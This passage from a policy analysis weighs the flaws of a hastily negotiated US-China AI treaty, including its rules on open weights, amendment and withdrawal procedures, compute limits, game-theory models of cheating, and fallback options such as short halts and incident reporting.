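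A ban on publishing weights is also easier to check than most promises about AI. Published weights are of little use to the public unless people can find them, so inspectors can find them too. It may be harder to prove who posted them, particularly if a government claims they were stolen.

Negotiators would still need a list of tests and a pass mark, and they could not write either in a few weeks. Scher and colleagues include joint work by the United States and China on standards for open weights, covering risks such as biological weapons, among the steps governments could take now. If those standards existed before a crisis, a hurried agreement could simply refer to them.

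## No workable way to amend the agreement

Most of these faults would matter less if governments could correct them quickly. A compute limit that is right at signing causes little trouble later if the parties can lower it every year. A hurried agreement would probably include an amendment clause, since almost every treaty has one and drafters can copy it from an older text. But the agreement could still be impossible to amend in practice if the clause let a government that liked the existing text veto changes.

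### Four ways to change what a treaty requires

Suppose Article 4 of an agreement forbids training runs above a limit, and a technical annex (a part of the treaty that holds numbers and lists) sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. Governments could later change their obligations in four ways:

- They could amend Article 4, for example to cover inference as well as training.
- They could adjust the number in the annex, if the treaty gives them a simpler procedure for that.
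- They could agree on an interpretation of the existing words, such as what counts as one training run.
- One of them could withdraw, which ends its own obligations and leaves the text alone.

Interpretation is the easiest of these. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969, contains the general rules on how treaties work. Article 31 requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider what the parties have since agreed about its meaning, and any later practice that shows such agreement. The parties could therefore decide, without ratifying anything, that a training run includes the compute used to generate training data, but they could not use interpretation to change a threshold of 10^25 to 10^24.

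Practice can also weaken a rule. If for several years every party counted only the final training run and nobody objected, that would probably become the rule's accepted meaning.

### The default rules

The Vienna Convention's rules on amendment apply when a treaty has none of its own. China is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

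Under Article 40, all parties may help negotiate an amendment, but it binds only those that accept it. Suppose the United States and 30 other countries lowered the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP and China declined. Only the old limit would bind China, and that limit would also govern relations between China and the other 31 countries. The United States would have promised to stay further below the frontier than its main competitor, so it would probably not ratify the change unless China did.

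A party that finds the treaty out of date can't easily escape it by pointing to changed circumstances. Article 62 sets three conditions:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

Better training methods would fail at least two of these conditions, because everyone expects them and they make it no harder to stay below 10^25 FLOP. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it hard to predict when a state could use Article 62, but suggests that one likely case is if a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Even that case might fail, because negotiators who had discussed the danger could hardly say they had not foreseen it. A party that succeeds under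 Article 62 can only leave or suspend the treaty, not obtain a better limit.

Domestic ratification adds more delay. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so 34 senators can block one. Treaty amendments normally go through the same process. In October 2016, governments amended the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to cover a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The United States ratified that amendment six years later.

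Governments in a hurry can avoid some of this. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, signature alone can bind a state if the negotiating states agree, and states can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally while their legislatures consider it. A state can normally end provisional application just by telling the others that it does not intend to join. A US president can also sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it more easily than a treaty.

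### Three procedures in existing treaties

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has one of the hardest amendment rules. Under the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, any party can propose a change, and if a third of the parties ask for a conference, the three governments that keep the treaty's official records must call one. A majority of all the parties, at least 96 of 191, must then approve the change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

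The same combination of states must then ratify the change before it takes effect, so each of them has a veto at both stages. There are no deadlines, and even then the change binds only the states that have ratified it. Scher and colleagues note that the parties have never amended the NPT and have instead adapted it through review conferences every five years. These conferences work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

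Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from changes to the annexes. Amending the convention is almost as hard as amending the NPT. A majority of all the parties must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. The amendment then binds all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away.

Changes to the annexes are easier if they concern only administrative or technical matters:

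1. A party sends its proposal to the head of the organisation that runs the treaty, who has 60 days to assess the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. It takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice of the approval, unless the council recommends a different period.

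This adds up to about 12 months. If there is an objection, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the parties, where two-thirds of those voting can still approve it. In October 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, three governments proposed additions to the list of banned chemicals. The proposal went to the conference, which approved additions in November 2019. They took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal.

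A government that disliked a lower compute limit would argue that the change was political rather than technical, and so belonged under the slow amendment procedure. Drafters of an AI agreement could learn from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids that argument for its list of chemicals by sending all changes to the list through the easier procedure. The convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections from the easier procedure because governments are especially sensitive about them.

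The Montreal Protocol goes further, because it can bind a state that voted against a change. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties can use regular expert assessments to adjust the cuts in production and use of chemicals already covered by the protocol. They must receive a proposal six months before the meeting that decides on it. They try for consensus and, if that fails, can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice.

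In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise. An earlier version of the rule, also published by UNEP, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest users could block a change together.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits by a vote only for chemicals already on its lists. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is why hydrofluorocarbon refrigerants took so long to add. An AI agreement built the same way could lower its training limit by a vote but would need a full amendment to cover inference. If developers moved their spending from training to inference, the quick procedure would cover only the less important use of computing.

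### How long a compute limit would take to change

The table shows how long it would take to change a compute limit under these procedures and those in two of MIRI's drafts. The shortest times apply if every official acts immediately and the parties waive every waiting period they can.

| Procedure | Who can stop a change | Normal time | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT amendment | Any nuclear-weapon state, or any party on the agency's board | Never done | Two rounds of consent, no deadlines |
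| Chemical Weapons Convention, amendment | Any party | Probably years | At least 3 months plus ratification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, annex change | Just over a third of those voting, after an objection | 12 to 20 months | About 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Just over a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | 12 to 24 months | About 6 months |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States or China, after 30 days | Same day | Same day |
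| MIRI's *Tentative Draft* | Half of the council members voting, after 30 days | Same day | Same day |

How long it takes to adjust the Montreal Protocol depends on when a government proposes the change, because proposals are due six months before the parties' annual meeting. A government that just misses the deadline has to wait for the following year's meeting. The adjustments that the parties adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect the next September, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Including the six months' notice, the process took about 16 months.

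These times are reasonable for chemicals but slow for AI. At the fast rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, a limit with a tenfold margin fails in about seven months, before any of the older procedures would normally finish. The procedures also start only when a government makes a formal proposal, and it might take months to notice that the limit had stopped working.

### A technical body that can act the same day

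The procedures in MIRI's drafts are the only ones in the table designed for this problem. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

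Acting on the same day is reasonable because the largest American site could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about six hours. The technical body would also have good evidence to act on, because it could test models that developers trained under supervision and measure how capable a given amount of compute now made them.

The weak point is that after 30 days, a government whose companies would suffer from a lower limit can restore the old one just by withholding its approval. The draft does not specify whether the head of the technical body could then issue the same change again.

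The *Tentative Draft* from If Anyone Builds It would let too few governments decide its limits. If its 15-member council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could keep a lower limit in force worldwide even if the United States and China voted against it. Neither would be likely to sign a treaty on those terms. Amending the main text would be too hard, because a single government could block any change by rejecting it.

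In the later agreement, an amendment takes effect for every member as soon as the United States and China agree on it. Other members can suggest changes but have no vote. The draft replaces the Vienna Convention's default rule, which would protect a country that disliked an amendment. France or India would have to accept whatever the United States and China decided or leave, and a country that leaves must give up its large chip clusters. This procedure is fast, but it would make joining much less attractive.

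### Finke on loosening limits

Governments will also want to know when the limits would end. Finke surveyed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria that, once met, would end the whole treaty. These treaties mostly deal with how one state can leave before the treaty's goal is met.

Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a stated condition for loosening a limit, and judges each type by four criteria. Finke ranks accuracy highest, meaning how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. Preservation of sovereignty is second, meaning how much freedom each state keeps to change its mind. Verifiability is third, meaning whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition. Precedent is last, meaning whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

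| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents for a period | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
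| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. "No AI incidents" gets a high grade for verifiability, although Finke notes that it can be unclear whether the AI system or its user was at fault for an incident. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause incidents on purpose.

No type does well on everything, so Finke combines several. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for loosening the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept these conditions themselves, because some will worry about AI more than others and an organisation deciding alone might be too lax or too strict. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement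 by two more or let it end.

Finke would apply restrictions at once and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later. This suits a hurried negotiation, because ministers could sign without first settling what safe AI would look like. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research and left binding cuts to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke puts the restrictions first because AI develops much faster.

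The plan has two weaknesses. Because extending the limits also requires agreement, a government that wants them to end can refuse to agree to anything for five years. The plan also provides only for raising the compute limit, although a fixed limit becomes looser as methods improve. If methods improve at the slower rate of threefold a year, then after five years a developer could do with a given amount of compute what would have taken 243 times as much at signing. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under the limit. The plan would therefore also need a procedure for lowering the limit during the five years.

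### How much notice a state should give before leaving

When a party cannot get an agreement amended, its remaining option is to withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and hostile states, and Russia had been unwilling to rewrite it to allow them.

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party to a treaty with no withdrawal clause usually can't withdraw unless the other parties consent. It can withdraw without their consent if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, but it must give at least 12 months' notice.

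A country withdrawing from the NPT must give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The members would need to be free of the limit before that country catches up, and the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

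Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up. The argument also assumes that members can't foresee or stop a build-up by an outside country. Faster construction would shorten the notice period further.

Scher and colleagues chose a 12-month withdrawal period because they worry about the country that is leaving. During that year, it would have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. They acknowledge that this goes beyond any withdrawal terms they could readily find in past treaties.

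Each notice period deals with only one of the dangers. Four months is enough to respond to an outsider that has to build a data center first, but an American or Chinese company already has one and could start a forbidden run the day its government left. Twelve months would deal with that if the leaving country cooperated, but it is hard to imagine the United States destroying its own data centers to withdraw lawfully. A government that had decided to race would more likely ignore the notice period. Drafters could allow four months when the technical body confirms that an outsider is catching up, and require 12 in every other case.

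### Whether easy changes weaken the promise

There is a serious case for making a treaty hard to change. A government that signs gives up something valuable because the others are doing the same. If a vote can change the terms next year, it doesn't know what it will get in return. Companies would also lobby at every review. France and Germany were asking for a higher EU threshold before the rules attached to it were enforceable. Scher and colleagues defend their consensus rule by saying it helps the agreement withstand short-term pressure to relax its limits.

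A consensus rule for amendments works well for a ban on a fixed thing, such as a nuclear test, but badly for a compute limit, which gets looser every month if nobody changes it. The rule stops governments from raising the limit, but it also lets any one government block the cuts needed to keep the limit's effect the same, so a government that wants looser rules only has to wait.

The Montreal Protocol is some evidence that members will tolerate binding adjustments, since, according to Finke, no state has ever withdrawn from it. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases they gave up, and AI companies have no substitute for more capable AI.

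One way to reduce the conflict is to make limits easy to lower but hard to raise. The technical body's cuts could stand unless both the United States and China objected, while any increase would need both to agree. The technical body and one government could then impose a cut on the other, which would accept it only if it trusted the technical body. A cap on each cut, such as a factor of three a year, would limit the damage from a mistake. Mistakes would still be hard to undo, since a government that gained from an unnecessarily strict limit could refuse to raise it.

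Supermajority rules work when many countries matter about equally. In AI, two countries matter far more than the rest, so a supermajority rule either requires both of them to agree, which gives each a veto, or allows the others to outvote one of them, and the outvoted country might then leave. The Montreal Protocol's double majority has the same problem if one of the groups is "countries with leading AI developers", because a majority of two countries is both of them. It would start to work if that group had five or six members.

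An automatic formula avoids the vote. The parties could agree on the day of signing that the limit falls by a factor r every year. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor g, the gap between the two closes at only g/r a year. With C as the compute the ability needs at signing and T as the starting limit, the limit lasts:

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g/r)

Suppose C is ten times T, and the limit falls threefold each year:

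- At g = 3, the gap never closes.
- At g = 10, the limit lasts about 23 months instead of 12.
- At g = 60, it lasts about 9 months instead of 7.

A formula that lowers the limit over time would deal well with ordinary progress but would hardly help against very fast progress, so the agreement would still need emergency powers. The formula also can't run forever, because a limit that started at 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^22 after about six years, and someone with 16 chips could then exceed it in a week. The parties would need a floor, or a date by which they had to choose a different kind of limit.

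Negotiators could also tie the yearly cut to measured progress, much as governments tie pensions to inflation. That would be more accurate, but governments would argue over the measurement. A fixed cut is cruder but much easier to write in a few weeks, since it takes one sentence and one number. Ministers would also decide on the future cuts at signing, when they are most alarmed, instead of two years later, when companies in their countries have had time to object.

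## A flawed agreement compared with no agreement

Even with a formula that lowers the limit every year, an agreement written in three weeks would probably contain several of the faults described so far. Ministers would still have to choose whether to sign it. People who disagree about that choice often have different alternatives in mind. They will usually want to sign if they compare the flawed treaty with an unrestrained race, and to wait if they compare it with a well-drafted treaty two years later.

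### What happens if governments refuse to sign

Governments that turned down a flawed text could end up in one of three positions:

- They never reach an agreement. Domestic laws, voluntary slowdowns by companies and the US-China incident channel would continue, but no limit would bind both countries.
- They reach a better agreement later. How much this is worth depends on the chance of it happening and on what developers do in the meantime.
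- They sign something narrower straight away, such as a promise to report incidents or a halt of a few months.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect the opportunity after a crisis to be brief, so a government that refused the text might not get another chance until the next disaster. Before a crisis there is no such opportunity to lose, so taking longer over the drafting is less risky.

### Barnett's argument for acting early

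In an August 2026 paper, Barnett rates how hard it would be to reverse each of 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new approaches, including inference scaling; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can run without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
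| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; company influence; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

The reversible items all concern politics or enforcement. A government that hesitates can change its mind, but any methods and models developed in the meantime will still exist.

Some of these developments are under way. Smugglers move chips without leaving the records that investigators would need. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and both large companies and small groups publish ways to train one model across many sites. In a defence of its draft treaty, MIRI similarly argues that the longer governments wait, the harder it becomes to stop a country that stays outside the treaty.

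How much this supports a hurried agreement depends on what the agreement covers. A ban on large training runs might delay a dangerous model by seven months to two years, based on the earlier figures for a tenfold margin. It would do little to slow the development of better methods unless it also restricted research, and it would prevent a dangerous release only if it included a clear clause on publishing model weights.

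Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return for any of these developments. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, which is reasonable. But the same argument would apply in any year, so it can't show that signing a particular bad text now is better than spending six months improving it. Barnett mostly recommends chip tracking, reporting and diplomacy, which are much more modest than a halt. The paper is therefore better evidence for those smaller steps than for signing whatever agreement is available.

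### The pressure to race

Scholefield and colleagues point out that without international collaboration, competition could lead states to neglect safety. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses illustrative numbers to model a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If both race, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 80 per cent. If both pause work on more capable AI for 12 months and continue safety research, it falls to 27 per cent.

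These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan assumes that development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the risk to 29 per cent, almost as low as a joint pause does. The agreement also lets the leader keep its lead and pause for longer. The benefit of a pause depends largely on what happens after it. With a joint pause of 24 months, the risk is 7 per cent if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both, but 79 per cent if the other country carries on and finishes too.

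Having no agreement may carry another risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. It suggests that the United States could demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, but this would not require a treaty.

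It is also unclear how much of the race is between countries. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley's leaders blame China for the race, though they seem to put the fiercest pressure on one another. If so, an American law could relieve much of that pressure without an agreement with China.

### Whether the exact rules can wait

Supporters of an early treaty often answer complaints about vague drafting by saying that governments work out exact rules during negotiation, once they share an aim. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to prevent nuclear weapons but could not agree on how. Over the following decades they agreed on test bans, non-proliferation and missile limits, each of which dealt with part of the problem. Trade negotiators also begin with a general wish for more trade and work out the tariffs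 later. On this view, talks on AI can begin before anyone knows the right compute threshold in FLOP.

The pandemic agreement shows that governments without a shared aim can produce a weak agreement. They called for it in 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading, but had very different ideas of what it was for. Wilkinson and colleagues find that its critical guidance, including on fair access to vaccines and on paying for preparation, is either missing or non-binding.

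The United States and China have so far shown only a narrow shared aim on AI. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Neither government has said it wants to stop or slow its own most advanced AI work. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

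The nuclear example is mainly a reason to start talks early. Seventeen years passed between the 1946 proposals and the first test ban, but ministers might have only a few weeks to reach an agreement after an AI disaster.

### The R Street objection

The R Street Institute argued before the May 2026 summit that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. In its view, a party to a treaty can leave openly and build what it likes while the others are still organised around the limits, as Japan did in the 1930s, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Both leave the parties that comply worse off, and R Street thinks AI agreements are especially prone to both because cheating takes few resources and is hard to detect.

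R Street also says that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". This is only partly right. Inspectors can count chips about as well as they could weigh battleships, but a chip count doesn't measure how capable a model is. The objection is therefore much stronger against a promise about capability than against a limit on large data centers.

Gan's model tests the claim that cheating pays. It gives each country the same invented values:

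| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other country does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other gets away with cheating | 0.6 |

With no monitoring, cheating is worth more than pausing, so both countries race. R Street is right about that case. With monitoring, a cheat who gets caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. If q is the chance of that, cheating does not pay when:

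1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) < 2.5

This holds once q is above 32 per cent, so imperfect monitoring could be enough here too. However, at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

On the same values, an honest country gets 0.6 if it signs and is cheated, 1.0 if it races, and 2.5 if the agreement works. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, signing is better than racing unless the chance of successful cheating is above 79 per cent. Much of the dispute over an honest party's risk is about how bad it would be to come second. R Street would presumably reply that falling behind is much worse than 0.6. If the value were −5, signing would be worthwhile only if the chance of being cheated was below 20 per cent.

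The longer a pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could also catch up. At the start of Gan's pause, a follower that secretly carried on would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, because it could no longer learn from the leader's new work. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. This leaves less warning, so the agreement needs more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months.

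The agreement would hold for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would not work even at the start if monitoring cost twice as much. Close rivals are harder to deter. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast, since Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In its main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The more reliable result is that R Street's objection becomes stronger as an agreement ages, unless the parties improve their monitoring.

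MIRI accepts a version of the same worry, that cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones outside the treaty raced ahead. It proposes a coalition to control chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing, so that outsiders lack the hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete. That might work for the full treaty, but a text written in three weeks might include few of these controls.

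### False reassurance, displacement and lost benefits

A bad agreement could also do harm even if nobody cheats. Leaders could announce that they had dealt with the problem, and voters and officials would stop paying attention to it. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it for AI because no AI treaty has limited anything yet.

A related fear is that a bad agreement would take the place of a better one. The evidence from past treaties is mixed. The weak ozone convention of 1985 led to binding cuts two years later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 led to the stronger World Trade Organization, but only in the 1990s. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no successor after the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues use that treaty to show how one of unlimited duration can end.

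A flawed agreement can also displace a better one only if a better one was available. If the opportunity for an agreement after a crisis would pass anyway, refusing to sign does not preserve it.

Analysts disagree about what would bring China to accept better terms later. China Books Review's *Before parity* (2026) suggests, based on the history of nuclear weapons, that credible talks on control have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on safety and wants maximum pressure through export controls to stop China from catching up, alongside a narrow dialogue. Both approaches could take years, so it is hard to be confident that a sound agreement would come soon after rejecting a flawed one.

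The last objection is that an agreement could block benefits AI might otherwise provide, such as faster economic growth and better health care. Finke says this is why most proposals for limits expect the limits to end. How much is lost depends on the clause. A limit on training mainly delays better models, and people can still use existing ones. An outdated limit does little to hold back the benefits because developers can get around it, but for the same reason it provides little protection. The objection is most serious for a strict limit with no end date and no procedure for raising it.

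### An invented calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, and they only show which judgements matter most. Suppose no agreement is worth 0 and a sound agreement is worth 100. Waiting gives a 30 per cent chance of a sound agreement and otherwise leads to none. It also costs 5 because of what happens in the meantime. Waiting is then worth:

0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25

If governments sign now, there is a chance r that they later repair the text and turn it into a sound agreement. If they don't, it is worth U, which can be negative. Signing is worth:

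100r + (1 − r)U

With a 40 per cent chance of repair, signing is better as long as the unrepaired agreement is worth more than −25, so governments should sign even a text that would do moderate harm if nobody fixed it. With a 10 per cent chance, the unrepaired agreement would have to be worth at least about 17, so a text that did nothing would not be good enough.

The next table shows how far U can fall before waiting becomes the better choice.

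| Chance of a sound agreement from waiting | Cost of waiting | Value of waiting | Lowest acceptable U, 40% chance of repair | Lowest acceptable U, 10% chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 25 | −25 | 17 |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | −50 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | −58 | −6 |
| 50% | 5 | 45 | 8 | 39 |

Someone persuaded by Barnett would consider waiting more dangerous, because an irreversible release could happen in the meantime. Anyone who expected governments to use the time well would think a sound agreement more likely.

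Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that repair is instant. If repairing a flawed agreement and negotiating a better one each took three of the next ten years, the lowest acceptable values in the first row would become about −17 and 10. The calculation also assumes that the two chances are independent, although signing a flawed agreement might use up the political will for a better one or create the institution that negotiates it.

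Averages can also be a poor guide when one outcome is an irreversible catastrophe. And countries would disagree about how much each outcome is worth. An agreement worth 40 to the United States might be worth −10 to India if India had to ask its competitors for permission to train models.

### Which of the five flaws matter most

The value of a flawed agreement depends on which flaws it has. Some flaws make an agreement useless (U is around 0), and others could make it harmful. The ranking below starts with the flaws that are hardest to tolerate.

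| Rank | Flaw | Repair after signature | Effect if nobody repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No workable way to amend | Needs the same consent that blocks other changes | Makes the other flaws permanent |
| 2 | Unclear rules for open weights | Parties can fix the clause but cannot recall released models | Possibly harmful |
| 3 | Capability promises no one can check | Takes years and requires access for inspectors | Harmful if only one side complies |
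| 4 | Terms that protect those ahead | Those who benefit can block it | Unfair but still useful |
| 5 | Outdated compute limits | Needs only a new number, if a procedure exists | Useless after a while |

An outdated compute limit ranks last among the flaws because a technical body could correct it in an afternoon if the treaty allowed it to. Without a procedure for such corrections, the same flaw could end the agreement within a year or two. This is the main reason a bad amendment clause ranks first, although it does no damage on the day of signing.

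The order of open weights and unverifiable promises could reasonably be reversed. Weak verification can sometimes be fixed later, as when inspectors gained wider powers under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty long after it was signed, but nobody can take back a published model. An agreement that exempts older models might also encourage developers to publish before it takes effect. But if R Street is right that a party that cheats could gain a lasting advantage, an agreement that only one side kept would be the worst outcome.

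Terms that favour leading companies would annoy many governments, but the agreement could still prevent a disaster. Such terms become a more serious flaw if they drive out countries that have many chips or can make them.

Using the first row's figures, and assuming an unrepaired agreement is worth 0, signing is better than waiting if the chance of repair is above 25 per cent. The chance is probably higher than that for a text with an outdated limit and a good amendment procedure, and probably lower for a promise not to build dangerous AI that has no inspectors and no procedure for adding them.

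### Texts drafted in advance

Governments could avoid having to choose between a rushed agreement and none by writing most of the text before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the 2016 amendment that added refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol. A full draft, led by the United States, was ready years before there was political agreement on it, so governments could adopt it fairly quickly. Informal discussions alongside the official talks let countries try out ideas without committing to them.

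In their view, states need to settle a ready-made agreement's scope, main obligations and language before a crisis, divide it into separate parts so that ministers can choose those that fit the crisis, and make sure existing bodies can carry it out. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to market shocks caused by AI.

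Drafting an agreement before a disaster would help most with the flaws that come from haste. Lawyers could define "deploy", decide who is responsible for a modified model and write an amendment procedure without knowing what the disaster will be. They should leave the compute limit blank, since a number chosen in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029, but they could specify how officials would calculate it when the agreement is needed.

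Wilkinson and colleagues would postpone decisions on enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the draft. That makes drafting easier, but governments would find those questions the hardest to settle in a hurry. A draft prepared this way might have excellent definitions but no provision for inspectors.

Preparation should improve both choices. It makes a hurried agreement less flawed and raises the chance that waiting will lead to a sound one.

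### A short halt

Ministers could also agree to pause large training runs for a few months while negotiators worked on the full text. Finke suggests a fixed time limit as one such stopgap.

A short halt partly avoids the problem of verification. In Gan's main example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start, and still needs more than eight after a year. A nine-month halt would therefore end before a follower that cheated undetected could catch up, though the leader would lose some of its advantage.

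This protects the leader better than the follower. A leader that cheated for nine months would extend its lead, and the follower might find out only after the halt ended. China might therefore want inspectors at the largest American data centers even for a short halt, and the United States would probably ask for the same in return.

Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the time to prepare to go faster, and that the end date gives everyone an obvious moment to lobby. If computing capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would restart after a nine-month halt with almost three times as much. A halt would be more useful if it also stopped developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models and required governments to declare their chips.

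The risk is that governments would renew a halt several times without ever writing the full agreement. In Gan's example, the halt would stop justifying the monitoring it requires after about a year and a half.

A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a treaty that would restrict development only when models come too close to causing global threats. Such a treaty would restrict little development if the danger is distant, and the United States and China could sign it without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. But safety institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, so the proposal depends on the capability tests that a hurried agreement would be least able to provide.

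### An agreement on incidents and information

The easiest agreement to sign would require each country to report serious AI incidents and share some information, without limiting AI development. An honest party would give up little, which is why R Street supports crisis channels and regular dialogue. Its main example is the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could be the start of such an agreement if the two governments defined which incidents they had to report. The 1986 notification convention was vague about when countries had to notify others. The United States and China could avoid this flaw by listing cases, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control or attacks another country's network.

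Governments could share information about more than accidents. Barnett suggests that they tell each other where their main data centers are and how capable their companies' unreleased models have become. Each could then judge whether the other was close to something dangerous, and if a treaty followed, inspectors would have an initial list of sites. Companies would object to sharing the capabilities of unreleased models, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

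The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It acknowledges that tests in both countries are immature and mostly unstandardised. Joint work on tests would be useful whether or not a treaty followed, because a capability limit needs a test that both sides accept.

Other proposals add a little restraint. China Books Review favours a "defensive catch-up period" when a new model goes well beyond the current best. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for shared warning signs with enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. A first agreement could include the warning signs, but enforcing the brakes would require the same inspections as a larger treaty.

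An agreement on incidents would not slow any of the developments that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. It might also let leaders claim they had acted. But it would leave the question of limits on AI open, because a duty to report accidents is clearly not such a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, within months of signing the test ban, so in that case the smaller agreement did not prevent the larger one.

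### Verification work that can start now

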